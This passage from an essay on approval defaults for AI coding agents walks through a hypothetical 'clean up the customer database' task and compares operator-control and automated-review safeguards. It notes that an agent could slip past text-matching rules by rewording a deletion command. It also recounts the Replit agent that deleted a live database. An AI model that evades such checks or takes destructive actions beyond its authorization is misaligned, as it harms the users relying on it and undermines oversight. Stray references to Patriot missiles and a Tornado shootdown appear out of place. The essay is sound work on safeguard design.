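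Anthropic's default is also less cautious than its advice on rare, serious changes to live systems. Anthropic advises users to review these changes themselves. Its reviewer blocks many of them by default, but once it decides that a user's message authorized a change, no prompt follows. Users who want a prompt have to add a rule that requires one.

### An agent asked to clean up a database

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to "clean up the customer database". The live database contains duplicate customers, phone numbers in several formats and a table called "orders_old", which the accounting department still uses for refunds. The job takes 400 database commands, of which 380 read data, 18 edit it and two delete tables.

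If the agent asked about every command, the developer would see 400 prompts, and the two deletions would be easy to miss. Supporters of operator control and of automated review would both want something better:

| Action | Default under operator control | Default under automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Run without asking, through an account that can only read | Run without asking unless data would leave the company |
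| Editing | Run freely on a copy, then ask once before changing live data | Let the reviewer decide, and block live changes the user hasn't clearly requested |
| Deleting | Ask about each table by name, and delete nothing without an answer | Block until the user names the table, then delete without another prompt |

Both sides agree that the agent can read data without asking for approval, because reading changes nothing and happens often. Patriot likewise searches for and tracks targets automatically in both firing modes. The main risk is a leak, since customer records are sensitive, and limiting where the agent can send data prevents leaks better than 380 approval prompts would.

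Supporters of operator control and supporters of automated review disagree more about editing. The first group would want the developer to see a summary before the live data changes, such as "merge 212 duplicate customers", with a few examples. The developer would then make one decision instead of 18, and the summary would be more like the plans that Claude Code's users often reject than the commands they nearly always approve. The second group would answer that the developer asked for a cleanup and that merging duplicates is plainly part of it. The summary seems worth the interruption, because a wrong merge can overwrite information that only a backup would restore.

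Under either automated review or operator control, "clean up" would not count as permission to delete "orders_old". Claude Code's reviewer is supposed to block the deletion of stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. If the developer replies, "Yes, drop orders_old too," that specific instruction can clear the block under automated review, while operator control would require one more prompt.

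The extra prompt would help only if it gave the developer new information. A developer who has just asked for the deletion will approve a prompt that merely repeats the command, but might stop if the prompt added that the accounting department had read the table that morning. The crew that shot down the Tornado could also have refused, but they had little information that gave them a reason to.

The products' defaults don't match either column exactly. Codex would normally ask before connecting to a database on another machine, because that needs network access. But if the database were a file inside the project folder, Codex's default would let the agent delete it without asking, and Git could not restore it unless somebody had committed a copy. In Claude Code, the developer could add a rule that forces a prompt for deletion commands even in auto mode. Such rules match the text of a command,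 so the agent might get past one by writing the same deletion differently.

A database account that cannot delete tables is a firmer safeguard because it doesn't depend on the developer's attention, the reviewer's judgment or the wording of the command. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a configuration that let the agent change live data. With a read-only account, the agent could not have deleted the database under any permission mode.
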